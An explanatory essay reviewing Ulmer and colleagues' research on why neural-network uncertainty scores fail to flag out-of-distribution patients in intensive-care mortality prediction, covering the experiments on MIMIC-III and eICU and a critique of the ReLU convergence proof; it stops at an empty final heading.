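# Dennis Ulmer's early work on why uncertainty estimates fail to detect out-of-distribution data

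## Using a model's uncertainty to spot unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input to a machine-learning model differs from the data on which the model was trained. It matters wherever people act on a model's output. Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to predict which patients will develop complications. Then a new disease arrives, the ward changes its admission rules, a sensor breaks, or the software moves to a second hospital. The network still produces a probability for every patient, and that number may not show that a patient is unlike any in the training data. COVID-19 posed this problem on a large scale, because models trained before the outbreak might have had no examples of its combinations of symptoms. Staff may notice the falling accuracy only after many patients have been harmed. A warning at the moment of prediction would let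 a doctor set that prediction aside, and the network's own uncertainty is the easiest source of such a warning.

Two papers by Dennis Ulmer and co-authors argue that a model's uncertainty is an unreliable way to spot unfamiliar inputs. In *Trust Issues*, published at a NeurIPS workshop on machine learning for health, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested a range of uncertainty methods on intensive-care records and found that almost all of them failed to pick out unfamiliar patients. In *Know Your Limits*, presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Ulmer and Cinà (2021) offered a mathematical explanation for networks built from ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input. Under certain conditions, the usual uncertainty scores for these networks settle at a fixed value as an input moves ever further from the training data.

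### What counts as out-of-distribution

Here x stands for a patient's features (blood pressure, heart rate and so on), and p(x) is their distribution in the training data. New patients come from some distribution q(x). Ulmer and colleagues treat a patient as out-of-distribution (OOD) whenever q(x) differs from p(x), and they call any such difference covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistician's word for a feature). Many statisticians use the term only when the link between features and outcome, p(y|x), also stays the same, but Ulmer and colleagues drop that condition in a footnote. Ulmer and Cinà also concentrate on changes in the features, which they simulate by multiplying a feature by larger and larger factors.

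This definition concerns populations, which limits what any detector can do. A patient from a new population may have exactly the same measurements as a training patient, in which case no method that uses only the measurements can tell the two apart. Researchers therefore distinguish near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, from far-OOD inputs, which hardly resemble it.

The definition also departs from common practice in image research, where a typical test is to train a network on handwritten digits and then show it pictures of clothing, whose correct labels are not among the network's classes. This can't happen with a network that predicts death in intensive care, because every patient either dies or survives, so anything unfamiliar about a patient has to appear in the features.

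### Accuracy, calibration and detection

On new data, a model can stay accurate, stay calibrated, and show through its uncertainty that the data are new, but success at any one of these doesn't guarantee either of the others. Accuracy is how often the model's predictions are correct. Calibration is how well its probabilities match observed frequencies, so if a calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% risk of death, about a fifth of them die. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and the share of correct predictions in each bin, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. Detection requires only that uncertainty be higher for patients from a new population than for familiar ones.

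Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model can achieve perfect calibration by always predicting the overall class frequencies. A model that assigned every patient the ward's average death rate would do this, but its uncertainty would be the same for everyone, so it could never identify an unfamiliar patient. Accuracy does not guarantee detection either. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested a speech network on noisy recordings, and its error rate rose only from 29.7% to 30.4%. Because the noise barely changed the predictions, the predicted probabilities were a poor guide to which recordings were noisy. An extra module trained on artificially distorted speech separated noisy recordings from clean ones far better.

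Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020) had already found the same split in medical data at Pacmed. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*, they report that groups of networks were best at assigning high uncertainty to their own mistakes on ordinary test patients, but did poorly at flagging unfamiliar ones. They also explain that a risk score doesn't measure how much a model knows about a patient, since a predicted risk of 50% may describe either a well-documented kind of patient, half of whom die, or a patient unlike any in the training data. Statisticians call the first case aleatoric uncertainty, which more data of the same kind cannot reduce, and the second epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce.

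### The methods under test

The starting point in *Trust Issues* is a single feed-forward network with ReLU units. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

(With two classes, the sigmoid function does the same job.) Ulmer and colleagues also include logistic regression, a simple linear model, for comparison.

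Temperature scaling divides the logits of a trained network by a constant, which the researcher chooses on held-out data to make the probabilities better calibrated. In a two-class task, how close a prediction lies to 50% depends only on the gap between the two logits, and the division scales every gap by the same factor. The order of patients from most to least certain therefore does not change, so temperature scaling can fix the network's calibration without improving its detection of unfamiliar inputs.

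Other methods make several predictions for the same patient, in the hope that they will differ more where training data were scarce. Dropout switches off a random part of a network at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout also leaves it on at prediction time and runs the same patient's data through the one network repeatedly. Bayes-by-Backprop learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number. Its training balances fit to the data against closeness to a distribution chosen in advance, and it then draws new weights for each prediction.

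An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. In a plain ensemble, the members differ mainly in their random starting weights. A bootstrapped ensemble trains each member on a different, overlapping sample of the data. An anchored ensemble draws random weights for each member before training and penalises the member for moving away from them, which keeps the members diverse.

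Density models ignore the outcome and model the features themselves. Probabilistic principal component analysis fits a simple Gaussian distribution to the training data and flags patients with a low probability under that distribution. An autoencoder compresses each patient's record through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it, and a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar record. An autoencoder doesn't estimate a density, but Ulmer and colleagues group it with the density models because it is closely related to principal component analysis.

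### Four uncertainty scores

Classifiers still need a rule that turns their probabilities into one number. Let K be the number of predictions for a patient, C the number of classes, $p_{k,c}$ the probability of class c in prediction k, and $\bar p_c$ its average over the K predictions. The two papers use four main scores between them.

- Maximum softmax probability is $\max_c \bar p_c$, the probability of the likeliest class. One minus this value serves as the uncertainty. It needs only a single network, in which case K is 1.
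- Class variance is the spread of the predictions, averaged over the classes:

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\left(p_{k,c}-\bar p_c\right)^2$$

- Predictive entropy measures how evenly the averaged prediction spreads over the classes:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_{c}\bar p_c \log_2 \bar p_c$$

- Mutual information subtracts from it the average entropy of the single predictions, and what remains is their disagreement:

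$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}H(p_k)$$

Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when one class has all the probability. Both papers reverse this in their prose, although their entropy formulas are correct. Ulmer's doctoral thesis, *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), which reuses the second paper, corrects the mistake. *Trust Issues* uses the standard deviation of the predicted probability of death instead of class variance. With two classes, this is the square root of the class variance, though the formula in the paper's appendix is missing a square.

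Suppose three networks each predict a probability of death for three invented patients.

| Patient | Three predictions | Average | 1 − maximum probability | Class variance | Predictive entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.97 | 0 |
| C | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |

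For patient A, the average prediction is 0.6 for death and 0.4 for survival, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. The individual networks' predictions have entropies of 0.47, 0.97 and 0.88, which average 0.77, and the difference of 0.20 is the mutual information. The class variance is (0.3² + 0² + 0.3²)/3 = 0.06. Patient B has the same average prediction and entropy, but the networks agree, so both measures of disagreement, mutual information and class variance, are zero. Mutual information is meant to separate these two cases, since patient B's outcome seems truly uncertain, while the training data seem to have allowed different answers for patient A.

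All four scores are low for patient C. That is right if C resembles thousands of survivors in the training data, but the scores would be just as low if C came from a population absent from that data. They depend only on the networks' predictions, so they stay low when the networks all extrapolate to the same confident prediction.

### Measuring detection

Ulmer and colleagues compare detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC-ROC. The curve plots the share of OOD patients that a detector catches against the share of familiar patients that it flags by mistake, as the uncertainty threshold for flagging falls. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD patient has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. If two OOD patients score 0.3 and 0.9, and three familiar patients score 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the OOD patient has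 the higher score in four of the six pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.67. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

A value below 0.5 means that the model tends to be more certain about unfamiliar patients than about familiar ones, which makes its uncertainty misleading in practice. At 0.2, the model is more uncertain about the familiar patient in four pairs out of five, so a doctor who trusted the most confident predictions would disproportionately trust those about unfamiliar patients. Reversing the score would help only if the hospital knew in advance that the next change in its patients would have this effect.

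*Trust Issues* also uses AUC-ROC to measure how well a model ranks patients by their risk of death. A model can score 0.85 on that task and 0.5 on OOD detection. AUC-ROC also doesn't depend on how rare OOD patients are, so when they are very rare, even a detector with a high score may raise mostly false alarms. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported a measure based on precision.

### Why uncertainty seemed promising

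*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples* gave the task its name, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), and showed that the maximum softmax probability alone was often effective. Hendrycks and Gimpel knew that the probabilities were misleading at face value. A digit classifier given random noise assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. But real digits received even higher probabilities, and the ranking was good enough for an AUC-ROC of 0.90. A classifier for photographs of ten kinds of object reached 0.95 against pictures of scenes. The results were much weaker when the new data resembled the old. A network that labelled parts of speech in newspaper text reached only 0.61 against blog posts, which the two researchers described as unusually close to the training data.

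*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) describes an early improvement, a way to widen the gap between the softmax scores of familiar and unfamiliar images without retraining the network. In its best-known result, the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted as familiar fell from 34.7% to 4.3%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

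There was also a theoretical reason to expect methods that gather several predictions to detect unfamiliar inputs. Many different networks fit the same training data about equally well. They have to agree near the data, but nothing constrains them far from it, so their predictions should diverge there and the disagreement should show that an input is unfamiliar. The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that the networks in the ensemble actually differ far from the data.

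Ovadia and colleagues tested these hopes on a large scale, using images, text and records of clicks on online ads. They wrote that predictions should ideally indicate that a model "knows what it does not know". As the data shifted, accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates declined for every method. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test data but lost much of its benefit under strong shift. Ensembles held up best on most measures, and five networks were enough for most of the gain. Most methods produced their highest entropy on completely unfamiliar text, but when trained on digits, most gave confident predictions for images of letters.

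Many readers concluded from this study that ensembles were fairly robust, but Ulmer and colleagues object that robustness to artificial corruption does not imply an ability to detect a real change in the data. The study provided even less evidence about hospital data. Most medical records are in table form, and the study's only data in that form were advertising records, which were shifted by replacing category values at random. Meijerink and colleagues doubted that this resembled the changes seen in hospitals, where a new group of patients is likely to have new combinations of features.

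## The experiments on intensive-care records

In all their tests, Ulmer and colleagues used the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. They used two public databases. From MIMIC-III, which covers one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, they took 21,139 stays, of which 13.23% ended in death. From eICU, which covers many hospitals across the United States, they took 38,072 stays, with a mortality of 12.53%.

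Each stay contains repeated measurements of 14 clinical variables, including heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, blood glucose and the Glasgow coma scale, a bedside rating of consciousness. A feed-forward network needs a fixed number of inputs, so the researchers followed a scheme used earlier by Meijerink and colleagues. They took seven overlapping pieces of each series (the whole, and the first and last 10%, 25% and 50%) and computed six statistics on each piece: minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skew and number of measurements. This gave 588 features per stay.

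The replication commands in Pacmed Labs' *ehr ood detection*, the code released with the experiments, cover ten models: eight classifiers and two density models. A random search over settings yielded small networks, with a single hidden layer of 30 units for MIMIC-III and 75 for eICU. The ensembles used the same settings.

Most of the classifiers predicted death well, with an AUC-ROC of about 0.83 to 0.85. Bayes-by-Backprop reached only 0.63 on one database and 0.61 on the other, because its training often failed to converge. Its results on unfamiliar patients have little practical value, since no ward would use a model that predicts so poorly.

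### One corrupted feature

The first test simulates a faulty sensor, a software bug or a typing error. The researchers multiplied one randomly chosen feature in ordinary test patients' data by a factor between 10 and 10,000 and checked whether the models became less certain. They repeated this for 100 features and averaged the results.

This ought to be the easiest of the three tests, since a simple range check would catch a heart rate 1,000 times too high. Yet detection by most classifiers fell below chance, which means that they were more certain about the corrupted records than about the intact ones. Meijerink and colleagues had seen the same with ensembles, and they offered an example that makes it less strange. If a model has learned that risk rises with body temperature, it will assign an extreme risk to a patient at 100 °C. No such patient exists, but the prediction is a natural continuation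 of what the model learned. (For ReLU networks, Ulmer and Cinà later derived this behaviour mathematically.)

The density models did better, as did two classifiers, the anchored ensemble and Bayes-by-Backprop. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that anchoring helped because it kept the ensemble's members diverse enough that their predictions differed far from the data. They attribute Bayes-by-Backprop's success to underfitting.

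The severity of the corruption depends on whether a feature is multiplied before or after it is standardised. Before training, the researchers standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If heart rate has a mean of 85 and a standard deviation of 15, multiplying a raw value of 90 by ten gives 900, which is 54 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying after standardising moves the same patient from 0.33 to only 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to a heart rate of 135, a value many real patients have. It also leaves some patients unchanged, because a missing value filled with the feature's mean becomes zero after standardising. If 40% of patients had such a gap, a detector could do no better than guess on them, and its AUC-ROC could not exceed 0.8.

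The code's documentation describes the test only as scaling a random feature by an increasing amount and does not specify the order. The main finding holds either way, because unchanged records move a score towards 0.5 but cannot push it below 0.5. But the order affects how much weight a mediocre score deserves, especially at the smallest scaling factor.

The researchers also changed only one of the 42 features computed from heart rate, whereas a real broken heart-rate sensor would distort nearly all of them.

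### Patient groups held out of training

The second test is closer to what happens in hospitals. The researchers trained the models on data that excluded all patients from one group, then compared the models' uncertainty about that group with their uncertainty about ordinary test patients. They did this for emergency and elective (planned) admissions, men and women, White and Black patients, and patients with several diagnoses, including kidney failure, epilepsy and thyroid disorders.

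Nearly every group went undetected, and on MIMIC-III the only exception was newborns. The density models also struggled, although they failed less badly than the classifiers. Meijerink and colleagues had better results in the earlier study, where a variational autoencoder (a model that compresses each record into a probability distribution) scored above 0.5 for every group in the same hospital's data. They concluded that such a model was the most viable option for risk prediction. The results for the simpler density models in *Trust Issues* support that conclusion much less strongly.

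The classifiers did especially badly on elective admissions, perhaps because of how the uncertainty scores are defined. About 13% of patients die, so most predicted risks are below 50%. In that range, predictive entropy and one minus the maximum probability both rise with the predicted risk, so a single network's uncertainty is little more than its risk estimate restated. Patients admitted for planned operations are usually less ill than emergency patients. If a network predicts a low risk for them, it will also appear certain, whether or not it was trained on similar patients.

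The success with newborns is less impressive than it looks, because checking patients' ages would have found every one of them. Meijerink and colleagues say the cohort of 21,139 stays included only patients aged 18 or over, and the emergency and elective groups add up to 100% of it, so the newborns must have come from outside the cohort.

### Significant differences and separable patients

To check whether the groups were detectable at all, Ulmer and colleagues compared each one with the remaining training patients, feature by feature. They used Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two means, with a threshold of p < 0.01. Chance would produce significant differences in about 1% of the features. The actual share ranged from 30% for men in MIMIC-III to 81% for elective admissions in eICU, so the groups came from different distributions.

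With thousands of patients, however, a t-test picks up differences far too small to help with any individual. Take a feature that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and let the means lie 0.2 apart. With 2,000 patients in one group and 18,000 in the other, the t-statistic is

$$t = \frac{0.2}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{2000}+\frac{1}{18000}}} \approx 8.5$$

which is overwhelming evidence of a difference. But the probability that a random patient from the higher group has a higher value than a random patient from the lower one is

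$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.56$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This probability is also the AUC-ROC of a detector that uses the feature directly, so a difference that no statistician would doubt gives a detector barely better than a coin toss.

A real detector does even worse, because the direction in which new patients will differ is not known in advance. If the detector flags values far from the training mean in either direction, its AUC-ROC on this feature drops to 0.506.

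Combining many weak features can separate two groups better than any single feature does, but how much better depends on the method. With 100 independent features of this kind, a classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups could reach an AUC-ROC of 0.92, while a detector that only measures distance from the training mean would get about 0.58. The 588 features in *Trust Issues* are far from independent, since they all derive from 14 variables, so the best achievable AUC-ROC for each group could be almost anywhere between chance and near-perfect separation. The t-tests cannot show where it is, but training a classifier with labels to tell each group from the rest would.

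Ulmer and colleagues recognized part of this problem. They plotted the elective admissions in eICU with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions while trying to keep similar patients close together. The elective admissions appeared scattered among all the other patients. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that it matters which features differ as well as how many. Their figures support this, since 81% of features differed for elective admissions, compared with 70% for newborns, yet the models did not detect the elective admissions. The results show that uncertainty failed to flag these patients, but they can't show that a better method would have succeeded.

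### One database against the other

The third test avoids much of this difficulty. The researchers treated all of eICU as out-of-distribution for models trained on MIMIC-III, then swapped the two databases. The two databases hardly overlap in a t-SNE plot, so here the two groups of patients were separable.

The density models did best, whether they were trained on MIMIC-III and tested on eICU or the reverse. Among the classifiers trained on MIMIC-III, the anchored ensemble and Bayes-by-Backprop were good at recognising eICU patients, and the bootstrapped ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout improved slightly on their usual performance. None of these classifiers repeated their success when the researchers trained on eICU and tested on MIMIC-III. Ulmer and colleagues therefore attributed the successes to peculiarities of the training data and of the particular weights the networks happened to learn.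 A hospital choosing a method based on one such test could easily have picked one that would fail on the next.

This is the strongest evidence in the paper against the classifiers, because overlap between the groups cannot explain their failure. It is less clear what the density models detected. The number of measurements is a feature, and hospitals differ in how often they measure. The blood-pressure fields also differ. Those in eICU are specifically for invasive readings, taken through a catheter in an artery, while those in MIMIC-III are not labelled as invasive. The density models may therefore have separated the databases by their record-keeping rather than by how ill the patients were.

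The mortality predictions fit that reading, because performance changed little between databases. Most classifiers trained on one database scored 0.87 on the other, slightly higher than on the database they were trained on. This doesn't mean the classifiers improved, since the score also depends on how easy the new patients are to rank. Ulmer and colleagues warn against relying on performance to carry over, and cite an earlier study in which models performed worse at a new hospital.

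### Undetected changes and harmful ones

Meijerink and colleagues had argued that overconfidence about an unseen group may not matter if the model's predictions for that group remain good. In their experiments, ensembles tended to be more uncertain about the groups on which they performed worse. The researchers considered this probably the most important property of an uncertainty estimate, more important than recognising every unfamiliar patient.

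The appendix of *Trust Issues* lists how well each model predicted death in a group it had never seen, so readers can check this argument against the later results. The table below shows seven of the MIMIC-III groups. The scores exclude Bayes-by-Backprop, and "fell" means that most of the other classifiers scored below 0.80, compared with about 0.83 to 0.85 on ordinary test patients.

| Group held out | Size relative to training set | Features that differ | Detected? | AUC-ROC for predicting death | Prediction |
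|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns | 15% | 70% | Yes | 0.34–0.47 | Fell |
| Emergency admissions | 87% | 59% | No | 0.71–0.75 | Fell |
| Kidney failure | 20% | 57% | No | 0.77–0.78 | Fell |
| Thyroid disorders | 8% | 39% | No | 0.81 | Held |
| Black patients | 10% | 51% | No | 0.83–0.85 | Held |
| Men | 55% | 30% | No | mostly 0.85 | Held |
| Elective admissions | 13% | 64% | No | 0.86–0.88 | Held |

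For newborns, a warning would have been essential, since the models tended to give a higher risk to the babies who survived than to those who died. But the models predicted death better among elective patients than among patients in general, so the missing warning would have done little harm to a doctor who trusted those predictions. Four of the six undetected groups in the table were harmless to miss in this way. A detector that flagged every man as unfamiliar would have scored perfectly on the researchers' test, but it would have made the system useless for more than half of the patients.

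That weakens the paper's result as evidence of danger, but there are two reasons not to dismiss it. First, AUC-ROC measures only ranking, so a network that has never seen a planned admission could rank these patients correctly and still overestimate the risk for every one of them. Second, a hospital cannot know in advance whether the next change in its patients will be harmless. Results on other tasks are less encouraging. *BEDS-Bench* (2021), a benchmark built on two public databases of patient records, found poor generalisation under shift for all the learning algorithms it evaluated.

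### The emergency admissions

Ulmer and colleagues warn of patient groups that models neither detect as out-of-distribution nor predict well, and they give the emergency admissions in MIMIC-III as an example. When they trained models without these patients, the models' uncertainty estimates were barely better than random guessing at recognising them as out-of-distribution. Most classifiers also scored only 0.71 to 0.75 at predicting which of these patients would die. A hospital using such models would receive poor predictions that looked as trustworthy as any others.

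Even if emergency patients are harder to predict whatever the training data, that is unlikely to fully explain the held-out models' results. Emergency patients are 86.57% of the paper's cohort. If they die at least as often as elective patients, then at least 75% of all pairs of one patient who died and one who survived consist of two emergency patients. A model with an overall score of 0.83 must rank at least 77% of those pairs correctly, even if it makes no mistakes on the others. Models trained on emergency patients would therefore score at least 0.77 on them. The held-out models did score lower because they had not seen emergency patients in training, though the loss may have been only a few points.

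The size of the group creates a more serious problem, because holding out 86.57% of the cohort leaves only about 2,800 of the 21,139 stays, with roughly 375 deaths at the average death rate. The models may have done badly because emergency patients differed from those in the training data or because there was so little training data, and the design cannot separate the two explanations. The cohort split is also an unrealistic example of a change in practice, since few intensive-care units would develop a model on planned admissions alone and later begin accepting emergencies.

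White patients make up 77% of the eICU data, and most classifiers trained without them still scored 0.81 on them, so removing most of the training data does not always ruin a model. But that experiment left nearly 9,000 stays, about three times as many as the MIMIC-III experiment that held out emergency admissions. In eICU, emergency admissions are 2.79% of the data, and the recalibrated network scored 0.82 on them after training on everyone else. This suggests that the damage in MIMIC-III came mainly from the shortage of data, though the two emergency groups may not be equivalent, since the small share in eICU may reflect a different way of labeling admissions.

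The evidence that models fail to detect these patients is also mixed. An earlier study by Meijerink and colleagues, on the same MIMIC-III cohort, found that ensembles detected emergency admissions more clearly than any other group. That study used 17 clinical variables instead of 14 and gave extra weight to deaths during training, and either difference could have changed the result. The example shows that a model can be confident and wrong about most of a hospital's patients, but it does not show how often this happens. A fairer test would train one set of models on the 2,800 elective stays and another on 2,800 stays drawn at random from the whole cohort, then compare both on the same emergency patients.

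## The proof for ReLU classifiers and its limits

Most of the classifiers in *Trust Issues* became more certain about a patient when the researchers multiplied one feature by a large number. *Know Your Limits* explains why this can happen. Far from the training data, a ReLU network's logits rise or fall at constant rates, and softmax turns the widening gap between them into a probability close to 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) had proved this for inputs whose features all grow together, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Ulmer and Cinà adapt the proof to a single growing feature and extend it to methods that combine several predictions.

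### Why the logits become linear

A ReLU unit is either off, in which case it outputs zero, or on, in which case it passes its input through unchanged. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by constants and adds constants. With one hidden layer, its logits are

$$f(x) = W_2\,\Phi\,(W_1x+b_1)+b_2 = Vx+a$$

where W and b are the weights and constants of each layer, and Φ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Multiplying out gives V = W₂ΦW₁ and a = W₂Φb₁ + b₂. Deeper networks have a longer product of the same kind. V has one row per class and one column per feature, and each entry is the rate at which one class's logit changes with one feature.

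All inputs with the same on-off pattern lie in one linear region, where V and a stay fixed. A network has finitely many such regions, and each is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

Multiplying a patient's heart rate by an ever larger factor, with the other features fixed, moves the input along a straight line unless the starting value is zero. The input can't leave a region and return, because the regions are convex and the stretch in between would have to lie inside the same region. Since there are finitely many regions, the input must eventually enter one that it never leaves. Ulmer and Cinà take this argument from Hein and colleagues. The MIMIC-III networks in *Trust Issues* had a single layer of 30 hidden units, and each unit can switch only once along the line, so the line crosses at most 30 boundaries.

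In the last region, every logit is a linear function of the growing feature. Suppose two classes have logits 0.5t and 0.2t + 0.6, where t is the feature's value.

| t | Logits | Probability of the first class | Entropy (bits) | Change in probability per unit of t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 5 and 2.6 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 50 and 20.6 | almost 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

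The network is close to undecided at t = 1 but practically certain at t = 100, even if nothing in the training data supports that certainty. Temperature scaling only delays the effect. Halving both logits lowers the probability at t = 10 to 0.77, but the probability at t = 100 still exceeds 0.999999.

### The propositions and the theorem

The main results in *Know Your Limits* cover the case where one feature, d, grows without limit. They all require V to have no zero entries in the region where the input ends up.

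- Proposition 1: the gradient of every class probability tends to zero, so that small changes in any feature no longer affect the prediction.
- Proposition 2: if column d of V also has no repeated entries, the probability of one class tends to 1.
- Theorem 1: if several ReLU networks each satisfy the assumption about zeros, then maximum softmax probability, class variance, predictive entropy and mutual information all settle at fixed values.

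Proposition 2 is the single-feature version of the main theorem by Hein and colleagues. Their theorem covers almost every direction in which an input can grow. It requires only that no two rows of V be identical, because different rows give different rates in almost every direction. Along a single feature's axis, two classes can have the same rate even if their rows differ elsewhere, so Ulmer and Cinà need a condition on the column.

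For a single network and the out-of-distribution inputs covered by Proposition 2, entropy and one minus the maximum probability both fall to zero, below their values for any familiar patient whose prediction is at all uncertain. The AUC-ROC for detecting these inputs then tends towards 0, which fits the below-chance scores on corrupted intensive-care records.

### Checking the proof

An independent check of the proof shows that one conclusion holds in more cases than the paper states, and that Proposition 1 is false as written.

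The four uncertainty scores converge even when V has zero entries. In the last region, the logit of class c is $v_c t + b_c$. As $t$ grows, the classes with the largest $v_c$ split all the probability in proportion to $e^{b_c}$, and the probability of every other class approaches zero. The scores are continuous functions of these probabilities, so they have limits too.

The same reasoning works along any straight line, so several features may change at once. This matters for the intensive-care data. A sensor that multiplied every heart-rate reading by ten would also multiply the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation by ten, but would not change the skew or the number of measurements. As the factor grew, the patient's data point would still move along a straight line.

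Ulmer and Cinà instead show that the gradients vanish and infer that the scores converge. That inference has a gap, because a function's gradient can vanish without the function converging. For example, the slope of sin(log t) tends to zero as t grows, but the function keeps oscillating between −1 and 1.

Proposition 1 fails when two logits grow at the same rate. Take the logits x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂, for which V has no zero entries, and increase x₁ from the point (1, 1). The logits always differ by x₂, which remains 1, so the probability of the first class stays at 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. Its slope in x₂ also stays at about −0.20, so the gradient never vanishes, however large x₁ becomes. A small ReLU network can produce exactly these logits wherever both features are positive.

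The mistake is in a lemma in the appendix, which takes one logit to infinity as if the others were constant. A footnote in the paper comes close to the counterexample. It covers the case where a column's entries are identical, which makes the probabilities insensitive to that column's feature, but it leaves out the remaining features.

Requiring one logit to grow faster than all the others fixes the proof. Exact ties should be rare in trained networks, whose weights start from random values, so the error matters little in practice. With a single logit and a sigmoid, the condition on zeros is already sufficient, because the sigmoid is equivalent to a softmax whose other logit is fixed at zero.

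### A constant score can be a high one

According to the paper's title, uncertainty estimation "fails at reliable OOD detection", but Theorem 1 shows only that the scores become constant. A detector that gave every distant input the same high uncertainty would satisfy the theorem and still detect them all. Proposition 2 rules this out for a single network, but for an ensemble the outcome depends on whether its members agree.

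Far enough from the training data, each member of an ensemble typically gives one class a probability of almost 1. The table shows the scores for an ensemble of ten such networks, treating each member's prediction as a vote for one class. Each member's own entropy is then zero, so predictive entropy and mutual information are equal.

| Vote | 1 − maximum probability | Class variance | Entropy and mutual information |
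|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9–1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.47 bits (0.33 nats) |
| 7–3 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.88 bits (0.61 nats) |
| 5–5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 bit (0.69 nats) |

The distant input looks familiar if the vote is unanimous and gets the highest possible uncertainty if the vote is evenly split. In between, detection depends on the choice of score. A 9–1 vote has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which is lower than the 0.56 bits for a familiar patient with a predicted risk of death of 13%, the average in MIMIC-III. The vote's mutual information is also 0.47 bits, but familiar patients usually score much lower on this measure because the members agree about them, so a single dissenter in ten could be enough for detection.

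In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) trained ReLU networks on simple curves and found that the networks typically continued the trend at the edge of the data. If the members of a plain ensemble have all learned that risk rises with heart rate, they will therefore agree in predicting death at 10,000 beats per minute.

Anchoring makes a split more likely. Where the data barely constrain how a logit should change, anchoring keeps each member's slope close to its own random value. This would explain why the anchored ensemble detected corrupted features that other ensembles missed. It also implies that anchoring should help least with features that strongly predict the outcome, because the data then push all members towards the same slope. Ulmer and Cinà leave open how diversity is linked to the final score. Counting the members' votes on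 the corrupted patient records would test this link directly.

### The half-moons illustration

To show the effect, Ulmer and Cinà trained small networks on the half-moons dataset, in which two classes of points form interlocking crescents in the plane. They used 500 points for training and 250 for validation. Most of the networks had three hidden layers of 25 units. The plots show large open areas where uncertainty stays constant far beyond the data.

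The exceptions lie along the decision boundaries, where the classes are equally likely and uncertainty remains sensitive to the input at any distance. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an input moving parallel to an axis eventually gets far from a slanted boundary. If the boundary is also parallel to the axis, the input never leaves it. Ulmer and Cinà say that V then has a zero entry. With two logits, however, a parallel boundary means that both logits change at the same rate, which is the tie that makes Proposition 1 fail.

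In one figure, about 6.3% of the plotted points have a V with at least one zero entry, and all of them lie in a single unbounded region. Ulmer and Cinà take this as a sign that their assumption usually holds. But the percentage depends on how far the plot extends, and it describes one network with two features, so it gives little idea of how often the assumption fails with 588 features.

In the plots of mutual information, Monte Carlo dropout produced a band of high confidence that reached well beyond the data. The band was weaker for the plain ensemble and almost absent for the anchored one. The voting example shows that a diverse ensemble's uncertainty can settle at a high value even when every member satisfies the theorem's assumptions, although Ulmer and Cinà describe diverse ensembles as cases in which those assumptions fail.

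A two-dimensional example can show that a mechanism exists and what its geometry looks like, but not how much of the failure on real data it causes. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) argue in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that such examples are misleading for image networks, where softmax confidence alone reaches an AUC-ROC of 0.75 to 0.99 in common tests. They attribute this to deep networks learning to respond to the features that separate the training classes. Unfamiliar images contain fewer of these features or combine them unusually, which tends to lower the network's confidence. Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images in the last hidden layer contributed more to detection failures than runaway extrapolation did.

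Pixel values have a fixed range, though, so an unfamiliar image can't be arbitrarily far away in the theorem's sense. Hein and colleagues also note that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images. The networks in *Trust Issues* had one hidden layer and received corrupted values with no upper limit, so they are more like the half-moons networks in this respect.

### The Bayesian reply

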